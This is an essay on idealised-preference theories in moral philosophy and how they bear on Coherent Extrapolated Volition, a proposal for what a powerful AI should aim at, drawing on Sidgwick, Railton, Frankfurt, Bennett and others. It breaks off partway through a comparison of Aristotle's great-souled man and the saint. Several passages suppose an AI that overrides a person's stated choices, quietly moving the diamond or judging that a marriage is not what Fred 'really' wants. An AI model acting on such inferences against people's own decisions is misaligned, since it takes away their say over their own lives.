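# When Ideal Selves Disagree: Conflicting Moral Ideals and the Extrapolation of Human Preferences

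## How a person's wishes can be idealised

According to several theories in moral philosophy, what is good for a person depends on what they would wish for if they were better informed and made no mistakes in their reasoning. The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth century. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies it to the problem of making a very powerful artificial intelligence safe. It proposes that the machine act on the wishes humanity would share if its members were improved in certain ways. The proposal is usually called CEV.

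Some of the improvements, such as knowing more, also appear in older theories. But Yudkowsky also asked what people would wish if they "were more the people we wished we were" (call this the wished-for-self clause), and people wish to be very different from one another. One man hopes to become gentler and more forgiving, while his neighbour wants to be tougher and more loyal to his own group. If each comes closer to his ideal, their wishes may diverge, leaving an AI that acts only on shared wishes with less to act on. How much this matters depends on the purpose of imagining these improved people, and Yudkowsky's purpose differed from that of earlier philosophers.

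### What an informed person would want

The simplest theory of a person's good equates it with whatever that person wants. This theory fails when a want rests on a false belief. Suppose a thirsty woman wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. The theory implies that drinking it would be good for her, which is absurd. An easy repair is to say that something is good for her if she would want it when informed. She would not want to drink from the glass if she knew what it held.

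This gives the right answer about the bleach without relying on an outside standard. Nobody has to rule that health matters more than thirst, because drinking the bleach would go against the woman's own wish to stay alive. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle preference autonomy. It holds that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. Harsanyi argued that when people say a man wants something bad for him, they can only mean that what he now wants conflicts with his preferences at some deeper level.

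Information alone corrects fewer of a person's wishes than one would hope. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick began from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and considered a man who drinks champagne knowing that it will disagree with him. The man foresees the after-effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do not influence his choice as they should. Sidgwick therefore required imagination as well as foresight.

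Sidgwick also thought that we could not settle the matter by waiting to see whether the man regrets his choice. Some kinds of conduct change what people desire, and a man may live until his death as "a contented pig", regretting nothing, when he might have been something better. Sidgwick's definition therefore relies on the man's present desires. A man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them. Sidgwick had doubts about this definition. He found it "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that people have anything so elaborate in mind when they talk of a man's good, and he leaned towards a view on which the desire for one's own good carries a command of reason. But he allowed that the definition was intelligible, and he saw that it contained no value judgement, only facts about what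 someone does or would desire.

Rawls (1999, first published 1971) adapted Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice*. A person's good depends on the plan he would choose after careful reflection if he knew all the relevant facts, made no errors of reasoning, had no misconceptions about what he really wants, and grasped what it would be like to carry out each plan. Hardly anybody is ever in that position, and Rawls did not blame people for a reasonable choice that turns out badly because they lacked some fact. Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences a person shows in behaviour from the true preferences the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind most conducive to rational choice. His conditions look similar to Rawls's, except for the one about state of mind, which is needed to set aside the effects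 of rage because a man in a rage may know every fact and reason correctly.

### From the informed self to the advisor

Suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight but does not know when it starts. Looking up the session times would be good for her, because otherwise she will probably miss the film. But her fully informed self would not want to look them up, because that self already knows them. So if her good were whatever she would want when fully informed, looking up the times would not be good for her.

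Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by explaining a fact about a thing by what would be true under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. Here, the information meant to improve the woman's judgement has also removed her need for information. The problem extends beyond errands. If a person who left school at fourteen had instead mastered higher mathematics, they might want nothing more than an evening with a hard theorem, but we can learn very little from that about how they should spend the evening as they are.

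Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question to avoid this problem, and the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents his theory as designed to do so. Railton starts from an actual person, A, and imagines a counterpart, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances, and no defect in his reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A footnote applies this to information. A+ wants no more information because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to seek some. So the filmgoer's counterpart would want her to look up the times.

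An *ideal advisor* is an improved version of a person whose advice shows what is good for the actual person. Railton's example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his ideal advisor, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot detect in themselves, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus also knows that Lonnie finds clear liquids distasteful, but in Lonnie's place he would want to want them. For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear liquids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The recommendation itself does not make them good for him.

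Railton admitted two problems with his account. Giving a person so much knowledge may disturb his psychology, so that A+ cannot fully set aside the desires that come from his own idealised position when he thinks about A. Rather ugly things may also be essential to some people's flourishing, in which case an honest advisor would recommend them. Railton would still call such things morally bad, but he denied that this settles whether they are good for the person. David Sobel and Connie Rosati later raised the harder question of whether a person has a single ideal advisor at all. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) raises a new difficulty for the account.

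### One judge for everyone, or an advisor for each

The ideal advisor is easily confused with the older *ideal observer*, a single impartial, fully informed judge whose reactions settle what is right for everyone. The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in 1952. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth analysed a moral statement about an act as a statement about how any ideal observer would react to that act under certain conditions. The observer knows all the non-ethical facts. If he had to know the ethical ones too, the definition would be circular. Firth conceded that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God".

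Ben-Moshe thinks this goes too far, because it is then hard to see how anyone could know the observer's reactions or why those reactions should bind human beings. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people construct in their imagination from everyday experience. They learn to see themselves through other people's eyes, discover that real bystanders are often ill informed or have a stake in the matter, and then imagine a bystander without those faults.

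Ideal observers have to reach the same verdict, whether they are godlike or modest. If two of them met all the conditions and still reacted differently to the same lie, Firth's analysis would not settle whether the lie was wrong. Ben-Moshe quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who says that if all ideal observers would agree about only some moral issues, the theory supports a position between objectivism and relativism.

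Different people's ideal advisors can disagree completely. One sister's advisor may recommend a convent and the other's the navy, and both may be right because they are advising different women. Railton saw no need to assume that everyone has the same basic interests; he expected people's interests to be alike only to the extent that the people and their situations are. Rawls went further and thought the variety was good, because no one can develop every human talent and people enjoy in others the talents they had no time to develop themselves. When we estimate what would benefit another person, he wrote, we do so "as an adviser, so to speak", and if she disputes our advice and ignores it, no question of justice arises. He did not think the same variety was good in people's conceptions of right, because people make conflicting claims on one another and, to settle them, need an ordering of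 claims that everyone can recognise.

The sisters' advisors become a problem when one decision has to cover both of them, such as whether the family house should go to the convent. Harsanyi faced this problem for a whole society, whose welfare he proposed to measure using everybody's true preferences. Sadism, envy, resentment and malice may survive full information and careful thought, so he excluded them outright.

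Rawls doubted that seeking the greatest satisfaction of preferences would reliably avoid injustice. He imagined a majority that abhors certain religious or sexual practices so intensely that the mere thought of them makes it angry. There may be no way to show that this feeling is irrational, and if it counts like any other preference, it may justify harsh repression. Rawls therefore wanted people to agree on principles of justice beforehand and give such feelings no weight against those principles. He relied on prior principles, and Harsanyi on a filter, because neither trusted improved preferences alone to produce a decent common decision.

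### Describing a better self and getting to one

Railton supposes that A has unlimited powers without explaining how he acquires them. This is *idealisation*, which means describing a person as having certain perfections, such as full information, without saying how they would reach them. *Extrapolation* starts from the person as they are and works out what they would become and want after specified changes or experiences. The result need not be perfect in any respect. For example, we extrapolate the woman with the bleach when we work out what she would want after glancing at the label.

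People extrapolate each other's wishes all the time. A page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the later writing about CEV appeared, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no juice but bring him lemonade, because you imagine he would want it if he knew what was in the refrigerator. The same page describes a man set on revenge against a rival family, who might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. A different talk, or the same talk with a different person, might have left him as vengeful as before, so anyone who extrapolates his wishes has to say which experiences count.

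There is also a difference between a theory of what value is and a method of finding it out. Railton offers a theory of what it is for something to be good for Lonnie, and a single clear case in which it gives the wrong answer counts against it. CEV is a method, more like a thermometer than a definition of temperature. A thermometer that reads half a degree high is still useful, and so is one that does not work below freezing, provided its owner knows. Some objections that would be fatal to a definition are therefore only warnings to someone designing a procedure. But a procedure, unlike a definition, has to work on actual, confused people and produce a result that someone can act on.

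LessWrong reserves the term "extrapolated volition" for a theory of what "right" means, and treats CEV as a related proposal for what to build. According to the theory, what is right is the outcome of extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions. Nobody can carry out the whole calculation, so everyone remains somewhat uncertain about what is right. People also can't change what is right by changing their own desires. A pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" refers to the outcome for you as you are now. Since the outcome is tied to one person at one moment, the definition does not guarantee that two people's extrapolations will agree.

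### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is for A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for B, the box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows where it is and hands over box A has followed Fred's request without helping him. It is less clear what the helper should do instead. Yudkowsky mentions advising Fred, letting him look inside, quietly moving the diamond, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. He also warns people against treating their friends this way beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks human guesses about other people are too unreliable, and the urge to interfere in their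 lives for their own good is too strong.

Yudkowsky had three reasons for wanting an AI to idealise the wishes of all humanity, rather than pursue a short list of values written by its programmers. First, human psychology has hundreds of drives, by his count, and a short list would omit most of them. An AI that followed such a list might protect people from harm but take away their liberty. Second, the programmers would probably share the moral blind spots of their time. Yudkowsky recalled how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and wondered which present customs would look as bad to later generations. Third, he saw no reason why the people who built the machine should have a larger say than anyone else.

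Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to hand the question back to humanity in a way that would let people answer it better than they can today. CEV was to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The answer might be a constitution, a quite different procedure, or no such AI at all.

The procedure works out what people would wish if they were improved in four ways. They would have *known more*, as Fred would if he knew about box B. They would have *thought faster*, which in Yudkowsky's usage includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. They would be *more the people they wished they were*, so that the procedure takes account of the parts of themselves they would change if they could, such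 as a hatred they are ashamed of. And they would have *grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people in company rather than "alone in a padded cell", partly because people live among others and partly because he hoped company would make them nicer.

Such a procedure will often fail to give one answer, even for one person. Yudkowsky uses *spread* to mean the range of results that a person's extrapolation could plausibly give. There is no spread if you are certain to want a banana tomorrow, or certain not to, but there is some if you have a thirty per cent chance of wanting one that depends on things no one can predict. In another of his examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what code he would want a safe AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different educations would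 produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs. The spread on this question is therefore very wide. Yet today's Fred, who does not know what a paperclip is, already would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with them. So one person's spread can vary greatly from one question to another.

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes that no strong disagreement counters. Wishes count towards it only where they are reasonably free of spread and of what Yudkowsky calls muddle, meaning self-contradiction. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's short summary of CEV, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of extrapolated wishes that cohere and keep the other options open, not that the wishes are bound to cohere. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*,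 gives two extremes: nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to end up as paperclips, but they might never agree about the best pizza toppings. Most of the things people fight over lie in between. Yudkowsky gave rules for how much agreement the AI would need before it acted, but he called his measures ad hoc and wrote that for all he knew he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

Arbital's version also differs from the original in the part that lets in conflicting ideals. In Yudkowsky's 2004 version, people become more as they wished to be. In Arbital's, they know themselves perfectly and have better self-control, or a better ability to modify themselves. Learning facts can bring people into agreement because the facts are the same for everyone. If the diamond is in box B, two people who disagreed about where it was will agree once they both learn this. But each person has their own standard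 for who they wish to be, and the 2004 procedure changes each person by that standard.

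## What "more the people we wished we were" asks for

An AI could correct Fred's mistake about the boxes without asking what he admires. To apply the wished-for-self clause, it has to find out what he already admires and dislikes in himself and change him accordingly. If he admired other things, the AI would change him in a different direction.

Yudkowsky included the clause because he thought every human being was "inconsistent under reflection". People want some things they do not want to want, and often still want them after learning more. A man can keep losing his temper even though he knows exactly how it hurts his family.

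### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he sincerely believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone, an idea he got from the people of his islands. The AI predicts that he will eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth, but that his wish to be free of hatred will still deepen for years. It then traces how he made the decision and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that protecting others is a rationalisation. Finally, it works out that if Fred hated less, he would give up the plan and feel horror at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

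The conclusion needs all of these steps. Many people profess principles they don't want to live by, so the aspiration is needed as well as the stated belief. The aspiration might have depended on the myth, so the AI has to predict whether it would remain without the myth. If Fred had no hidden hatred, his claim that Steve hurts people would be an ordinary factual claim, which the AI would check under "knew more".

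Yudkowsky calls the result a "medium-distance" volition. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept a short-distance wish as soon as he heard it, while a medium-distance one would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would see Fred's regret after losing his hatred much as we see his regret after opening the empty box, and would call the distance short.

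The comparison is imperfect because learning a fact leaves Fred's desires unchanged, while reducing his hatred alters them. When he learns where the diamond is, he regrets his guess because he still wants what he wanted before. He feels the horror only as a result of the change in what he wants.

Yudkowsky sums up the clause by contrasting "human", meaning what we are, with "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were. Much of the contrast's appeal comes from the ordinary sense of "humane", which includes kindness. But by Yudkowsky's definition, ruthlessness is humane for a man who wishes he were more ruthless. Yudkowsky partly recognized this danger, asking what would happen if only a few people wished to be better in a way that would overcome their own nastiness. He thought this unlikely because the wish seemed universal across cultures, but he was relying on intuition and called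 his own reasoning worthless.

### Fred and Susie

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) tested the argument by keeping its wording and changing its subject. In his version, Fred has decided to marry Susie and says it is because she is so smart and sexy. He believes that sex appeal is never an appropriate reason to marry, and he hopes to become a celestial being who does not lust. As before, he would still hope to be free of lust even if he stopped believing in celestial beings. The AI discovers that Fred wants Susie because she reminds him of his mother. With less of that unconscious attraction, he would call off the wedding and feel disgust at his earlier self. By the same argument, then, the decision to marry Susie is not part of Fred's volition either.

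Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of any being that reasoned about them like this and then told them it knew what they really wanted. He concluded that Yudkowsky's "volition" has little to do with the word's usual meaning, under which Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

The rewrite shows that the form of the reasoning does not explain why the first verdict is attractive. Readers already think that Fred should not murder Steve, and most of them share his ideal of a life without hatred, while few share the ideal of a life without lust. The final step, in which the AI reduces a feeling and checks whether the decision survives, is not an independent test, because almost any decision that rests on a feeling would fail it. A mother who no longer loved her son, for example, may see no reason to sit up with him at night. The verdict in each case therefore depends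 on Fred's ideal, which determines that his hatred, or his attraction to Susie, is the feeling to reduce.

Yudkowsky could accept the second verdict. If Fred's wish to be free of lust would deepen for years, and he would come to feel disgust at the marriage, a friend who could foresee this might have doubts about the wedding too. The verdict seems absurd partly because we find it hard to believe in such a Fred. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI set a few background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone, so he didn't want it to break off engagements. But when the AI worked out what humanity wants, it would still not count marrying Susie among Fred's wishes.

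Another of Goertzel's objections was that a man with inconsistent sides could grow into many different Freds, and an AI that averaged them would have to choose what kind of average to take. Fred might "really" want to marry Susie under one kind of average but not under another. Goertzel also thought that finding out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way is part of being Fred, and that an AI that decides this for him and arranges his world accordingly takes away some of his humanity.

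Yudkowsky agreed, at least in part, about the many possible Freds. He wrote that including a person's wish to be better can either widen or narrow the spread of their extrapolation. Someone who has not settled what kind of person to be may be uncertain about millions of later decisions that depend on it. But someone who cannot choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

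### Removing, strengthening and becoming

The clause could mean that the AI should remove the desires a person disowns, strengthen the traits they admire, or turn them completely into the person they wish they were. Yudkowsky's text gives some support to each reading. Fred's hatred of Steve is a disowned desire, and the AI reduces it. The nicer person who moves to Australia has more of a trait that he presumably admires. The definition of "humane" as what we wish we were describes the ideal itself, although the word "more" in the clause suggests moving only part of the way toward it.

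Removing the desires Fred disowns requires the least knowledge from the AI. It has to know which desires those are and what he would be like without them, and the rest of him stays the same. To strengthen a trait, the AI also has to know how far to go. A man who admires generosity doesn't usually wish he were so generous that his children would go without dinner, and he may never have thought about how generous he would like to be.

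Turning someone into the person they admire requires a complete description of that person, which hardly anyone has. Fred's celestial being does not hate, but Fred has no idea what it thinks about property or how it would raise a child. Even people who have worked hard at an ideal may understand it only in part. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes aspirants, people who are trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully have, such as a love of some art or a religious faith. They keep trying to get it right without knowing exactly what getting it right would mean. If an AI filled the gaps from an aspirant's present description, it might build a person around a beginner's misunderstandings, which the aspirant would recognise as mistakes a few years later.

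Yudkowsky also warned that extrapolating the wish to be better may take a person very far from their present self, and that they may eventually become too powerful and alien for their present self to understand. He proposed letting such distant selves forbid things more easily than they could order them. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The rule limits the damage from a mistaken picture of the ideal person when the mistake would lead the AI to do something, but not when it would lead the AI to forbid something.

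The word "wished" is ambiguous. A personal ideal may be a picture of the kind of person someone would like to be, or of the kind they think a person should be, and the two can differ. Riggle's *Personal Ideals as Metaphors* describes someone who thinks he should be meek and kind but can't help being drawn to irreverence. Yudkowsky wrote of both "the people we wished we were" and "our wish to be better people", and the two phrases would imply different improvements for this man.

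### Desires about desires

Fred's wish to be free of hatred is a *second-order desire*, a desire about his own desires. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is. He was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. A man curious about addiction may want to know what it is like to crave heroin but not want to act on the craving. An unwilling addict has the craving but wants to act on his desire to abstain. Frankfurt held that the addict identifies with the desire to abstain, which makes it more truly his own than the craving.

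In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described people as dividing themselves into a half that observes and a half that is observed. They notice what they feel, approve or disapprove of it, and want to stay as they are or become different. He thought this division has great advantages but also harms us by spoiling our spontaneity and exposing us to psychological disorders. Making us "more the people we wished we were" would end the division by changing the observed half to suit the observing half.

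The philosopher David Lewis proposes a related idea in *Dispositional theories of value* (2009). He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it, and that valuing a thing means desiring to desire it. So a woman who never feels like helping strangers but wishes she did already values helping them.

Lewis defines what is valuable as what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. Under CEV's wished-for-self clause, the AI instead changes the person to fit that desire, then asks what the changed person wants about everything else. If a woman wishes she were less timid, Lewis can conclude that she values boldness. CEV would make her bolder, and she might then favour a war she had dreaded when she was timid.

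A second-order desire may not deserve this much weight. Watson (1975) pointed out in *Free Agency* that desires about desires are themselves just desires. If Fred hates Steve but wants not to hate him, the second desire is one more desire in the conflict, and being second-order doesn't give it priority. Fred may not even care which of his second-order desires prevails, and appealing to his desires about those desires raises the same question again. Frankfurt had foreseen this and replied that a person can commit himself so decisively to one desire that no question remains at any higher level. Watson thought that this reply either cut off the series arbitrarily or gave up the theory. If commitment is what settles the conflict, a person could just as well commit himself to a course of action, without any desire about his desires.

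Watson's own account distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, or thinking it good. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, yet see nothing good in doing it. She disowns the urge and wishes not to be moved by it because she judges the act worthless. A person's values, in Watson's sense, are the principles and ends that the person would put forward, calmly and without self-deception, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On this account, the AI should look for Fred's values, and give weight to his desires about his desires only where they express those values.

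That would help with Fred and Susie. Watson observed that upbringing can leave people with aversions they do not endorse. Someone taught that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies continuing the marriage. Fred's disapproval of sex appeal may be an aversion of this kind, in which case the AI should not use it to edit him. Yudkowsky's AI checks whether Fred's aspiration would grow stronger over the years, but an aversion left over from childhood can grow stronger too, so the AI would also have to find out why the aspiration would grow.

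The same wish can also express different values. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life. The first man sees no reason to act on his inclinations and thinks he loses nothing by forgoing sex. The celibate thinks he is giving up something good for something better. Both might say they wished they felt less desire, but an AI that removed the celibate's desire would also remove something he values, so he might not welcome the change.

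### Ideals worse than feelings

Watson's account still leaves the AI relying on a person's considered judgement, which may be terrible. Fred's example goes so well because his ideal is kinder than his feelings. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) discussed three people with what he called bad moralities, meaning principles he deeply disapproved of and expected his readers to reject as well. He compared these principles with the people's *sympathies*, his term for every sort of fellow-feeling, from pity to a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone.

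In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to torment him. The only morality he knows is that of rural Missouri, where a slave is property, so he believes he is wronging Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaway slaves question him, he can't bring himself to do it. He lies to them, and then despises himself for his weakness. Bennett noticed that Huck has many arguments for handing Jim over and none against it, only the sick feeling that Jim's gratitude gives him.

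At that moment, the person Huck wishes he were would hand Jim over. Jim goes back to slavery whether the AI removes the pity Huck regards as a weakness, strengthens his resolve, or turns him into the upright boy he imagines. The result would change soon afterwards, because once Huck is back on the raft he gives up on morality altogether and decides to do whatever comes handiest. His extrapolated wishes about Jim might therefore depend on whether the AI started from Huck in the canoe or Huck back on the raft.

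Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told a group of SS generals that it was glorious to have carried out the extermination of the Jews and to have remained "decent fellows". He wanted his men to keep their pity but act against it, and he spoke of a narrow path between becoming heartless and breaking down. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a division in his mind. Yudkowsky worried about people who have no wish to be better, but Himmler wished very much to be better by his own standard. If he had come closer to that standard, he would have kept murdering people and suffered less over it.

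Bennett thought Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, had an even worse morality than Himmler. Edwards taught that human beings deserve to suffer in hell forever, and that the saints in heaven will see the torments of the damned, feel no pity, and rejoice. Edwards seems to have felt little conflict over this, and Bennett suspected ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life. If Edwards hoped to become like the saints he described, making him more the person he wished he were would have removed whatever pity he had.

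Reversing the rule so that feelings always override ideals would not solve the problem. Bennett refused to give sympathy what he called a "blank cheque". A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should probably hand the child over despite her sympathy. Principles also guide people when they are too angry or depressed to feel sympathy. According to Bennett, Huck failed to see that he could keep his principles under review and let his sympathies influence them. Something like this happened to the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism after seeing what it did to people. The wished-for-self clause includes no way for sympathies to influence principles, so any change in Huck's principles would have to come from other parts of CEV, such as knowing more about what slavery does to people.

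Bennett also thought that nobody can coherently call their own present morality bad, any more than they can believe something and call it false. But people can suspect that their morality could be improved, meaning that it could change in ways they would later be glad of. Fred's later horror at his plan to kill Steve fits this description. But a Himmler who had become harder would presumably have been glad of it too. Someone who has moved towards an ideal will tend to judge the move by that ideal, so an extrapolated person's approval of the change is weak evidence that it was an improvement.

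### Acting out an ideal

Velleman (2002) argued in *Motivation by Ideal* that emulating an ideal is like a game of make-believe and can lead people to act irrationally. He defined an ideal as a picture of someone else, or of oneself as one has not yet become, that a person can get carried away with acting out.

Velleman used to practise Tae Kwon Do with his wife, and they regularly tried to kick each other in the head. While they sparred, each imagined a deadly fight. They weren't thinking about their respect for each other, but it still held them back. When such restraint fails, people get carried away. For example, a philosopher in an argument may keep pressing his point even though he sees that he is upsetting colleagues whose goodwill matters more to him.

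A person can also get carried away in a good direction. A colleague of Velleman's wanted to give up smoking but could always see that the next cigarette was worth having, since he could just quit after it. So he stopped thinking of himself as a smoker. Velleman suggests that his colleague pretended to be a man with no craving for cigarettes, and treated withdrawal symptoms as irritations with no particular cause. This was irrational in one way, because he ignored facts that gave him real reasons to smoke. But it worked, and it left him with fewer conflicting reasons and made him a more rational person.

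CEV is based on what people would want if they thought better and were closer to their ideals. If Velleman is right, being closer to an ideal can interfere with thinking better. An AI can avoid some of this problem, because it can calculate what a non-smoker would want without anyone having to act like one. But an ideal may still leave out reasons that matter to the actual person. The smoker was better off without the reasons he ignored, but a man whose ideal is to be a tireless worker may ignore reasons that involve his children.

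Riggle illustrates this with his own wish to be a philosopher. He loves art, skates, makes music, writes fiction and sometimes makes bad arguments. The philosopher he imagines stays up late over hard problems, can argue any point, and is aloof. On Velleman's account, he would have to ignore the skating and the music to act out this character, because they don't suit it. An AI that turned him into the character would remove them, though he never disowned either.

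Riggle prefers to treat ideals as metaphors. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he sees her in a new light without pretending that she is a ball of fire or forgetting anything about her. Riggle thinks that people can look at themselves in a similar way, keeping their actual commitments in view, and that acting on an ideal is then typically rational. If he is right, an AI that deletes everything the ideal leaves out has misunderstood what the person wished for. Velleman himself made an exception for Immanuel Kant's moral ideal, a will moved by respect for the moral law. Unlike most people's ideals, this one requires no pretending, because anyone who emulates such a will out of respect for the law is already moved by that respect.

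### Who decides what counts as better

If the AI is to improve Fred by his own standard, some version of Fred has to supply that standard. Present-day Fred may be confused, which is the reason for improving him. But the improved Fred can't supply it, because he doesn't exist until someone has chosen the improvement.

Yudkowsky answered a version of this worry when a correspondent, Samantha Atkins, suggested that the best vision of the future might belong to a few rare people, and that others would share it once they were wise enough. He asked how the AI could know what "wiser" means except from people's own judgement of wisdom. He also pointed out that the questions have to come in a workable order. Asking which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier gets nowhere, because nobody has said what flongy means. The AI can instead start by asking which definition of wisdom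 you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, since it can work out both without knowing what wisdom is. The answer describes a slightly wiser you. The AI can then ask that person for a better definition and repeat the process, tracking how far it has moved from the person it started with. Yudkowsky compared this to climbing a mountain from "the foothills of your current self", and said that your volition cannot pull you up from above like a skyhook.

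The order also matters for particular desires. CEV first determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition, and then what kind of AI that volition would want. Yudkowsky gave the same kind of answer to people who would simply tell the AI to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. They had used their own judgement to decide that compassion is good and hatred bad, and he wanted the AI to start from the human ability to make such judgements rather than from a list of emotions approved by the programmers.

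This removes the logical circle, because at every stage someone already specified makes the next judgement. But the result may depend on the order of the stages. If Huck learned more about slavery before anyone consulted his ideal, he might no longer admire the boy who hands Jim over. If the AI made him more resolute first, he might hand Jim over before he had learned anything. Yudkowsky was willing to let the procedure try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement among people, so he did not think only one order could be correct.

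The steps also may not lead anywhere better. They can end in a steady state, where the person no longer wants to revise the definition of wisdom, but Edwards might have reached that state very early.

Callard would object to deriving the ideal self from the person's present values. Adapting an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson, she points out that if a person's new values follow from the old ones, the person is only working out what they were already committed to. If the new values don't follow, the person has changed but did not bring about the change themselves. Callard's solution is to give authority to the later self. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, and her present efforts succeed or fail by that person's standards, although that person does not exist yet. This may well describe how learning to love music feels, but it gives an AI little guidance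 when it can consult only the present person and must choose among several possible later selves, each with its own standard.

Yudkowsky's procedure starts from each person's current judgement, so it doesn't have to choose among moral ideals in advance. As a result, Fred and Steve could both follow every step correctly and still end up with different ideas of what a better person is.

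## Ideals of the person that conflict

Fred and Steve could end up far apart, because people admire very different lives. The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson described some of these lives in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961). One person's ideal is to forget himself in duty or in the service of others, while another's is a life of honour and magnanimity. Some people long for contemplation and retreat, others for action and power. Still others want to refine their taste for luxury, work side by side with comrades, enjoy a subtle and complicated social life, or stay close to nature. Strawson thought that any of these could form the core of a personal ideal, as could many others.

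Combining these ideals into one good life, with some duty, some luxury and the occasional walk in the woods, creates another ideal and changes the ones it combines. An ascetic who regularly makes time for fine wine, for example, is no longer much of an ascetic. Strawson granted that a few exceptional people may have a composite ideal of this kind. But he called the ethical the region "where there are truths but no truth", and he saw the same problem with combining the profound sayings on human nature that readers find in Pascal, Nietzsche or Tolstoy. Each saying convinces us while we are absorbed in it, but they contradict one another, and working them into a single system would destroy what made them convincing.

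Strawson's one example is the failed friendship between the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence. Russell tried to find something in what Lawrence said and decided there was nothing. Lawrence told Russell to go back to mathematics and stop talking about human beings. Strawson imagines a spectator who knows both outlooks and may say that both men are right, Russell speaking for civilisation and Lawrence for life. Strawson thought it absurd to hope that anyone could reconcile the two attitudes, but reasonable to want both to continue, in conflict. The spectator's acceptance of both attitudes would not help an AI that had to extrapolate the preferences of Russell and Lawrence themselves, since neither man shared it.

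### The great-souled man and the saint

Strawson mostly asserts that ideals clash rather than showing it. The clash is easier to see between Aristotle's great-souled man and the humble Christian saint, two figures people have studied for centuries.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the great-souled man rightly thinks he deserves great things. Aristotle calls a man who thinks he deserves less than he does small-souled, and considers this a worse fault than vanity. By contrast, Robert Adams (1984) says in *Saints* that humility is essential for a saint. St Benedict's sixth-century rule for monks sets out twelve steps of humility, and at the seventh the monk believes in his heart that he is lower than everyone else.

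Their attitudes to honour differ in the same way. Aristotle's great-souled man cares about honour more than any other external good. He accepts great honours from good people with moderate pleasure, as his due, and despises honours from just anyone. He undertakes few things, all of them great. A saint gives the credit to God, and Adams thinks humility may even require her to spend long stretches doing nothing important. The great-souled man is also glad to give help but ashamed to receive it, and he repays a favour with a larger one to put the other person in his debt, whereas Francis of Assisi gave away everything he had and begged for his food.

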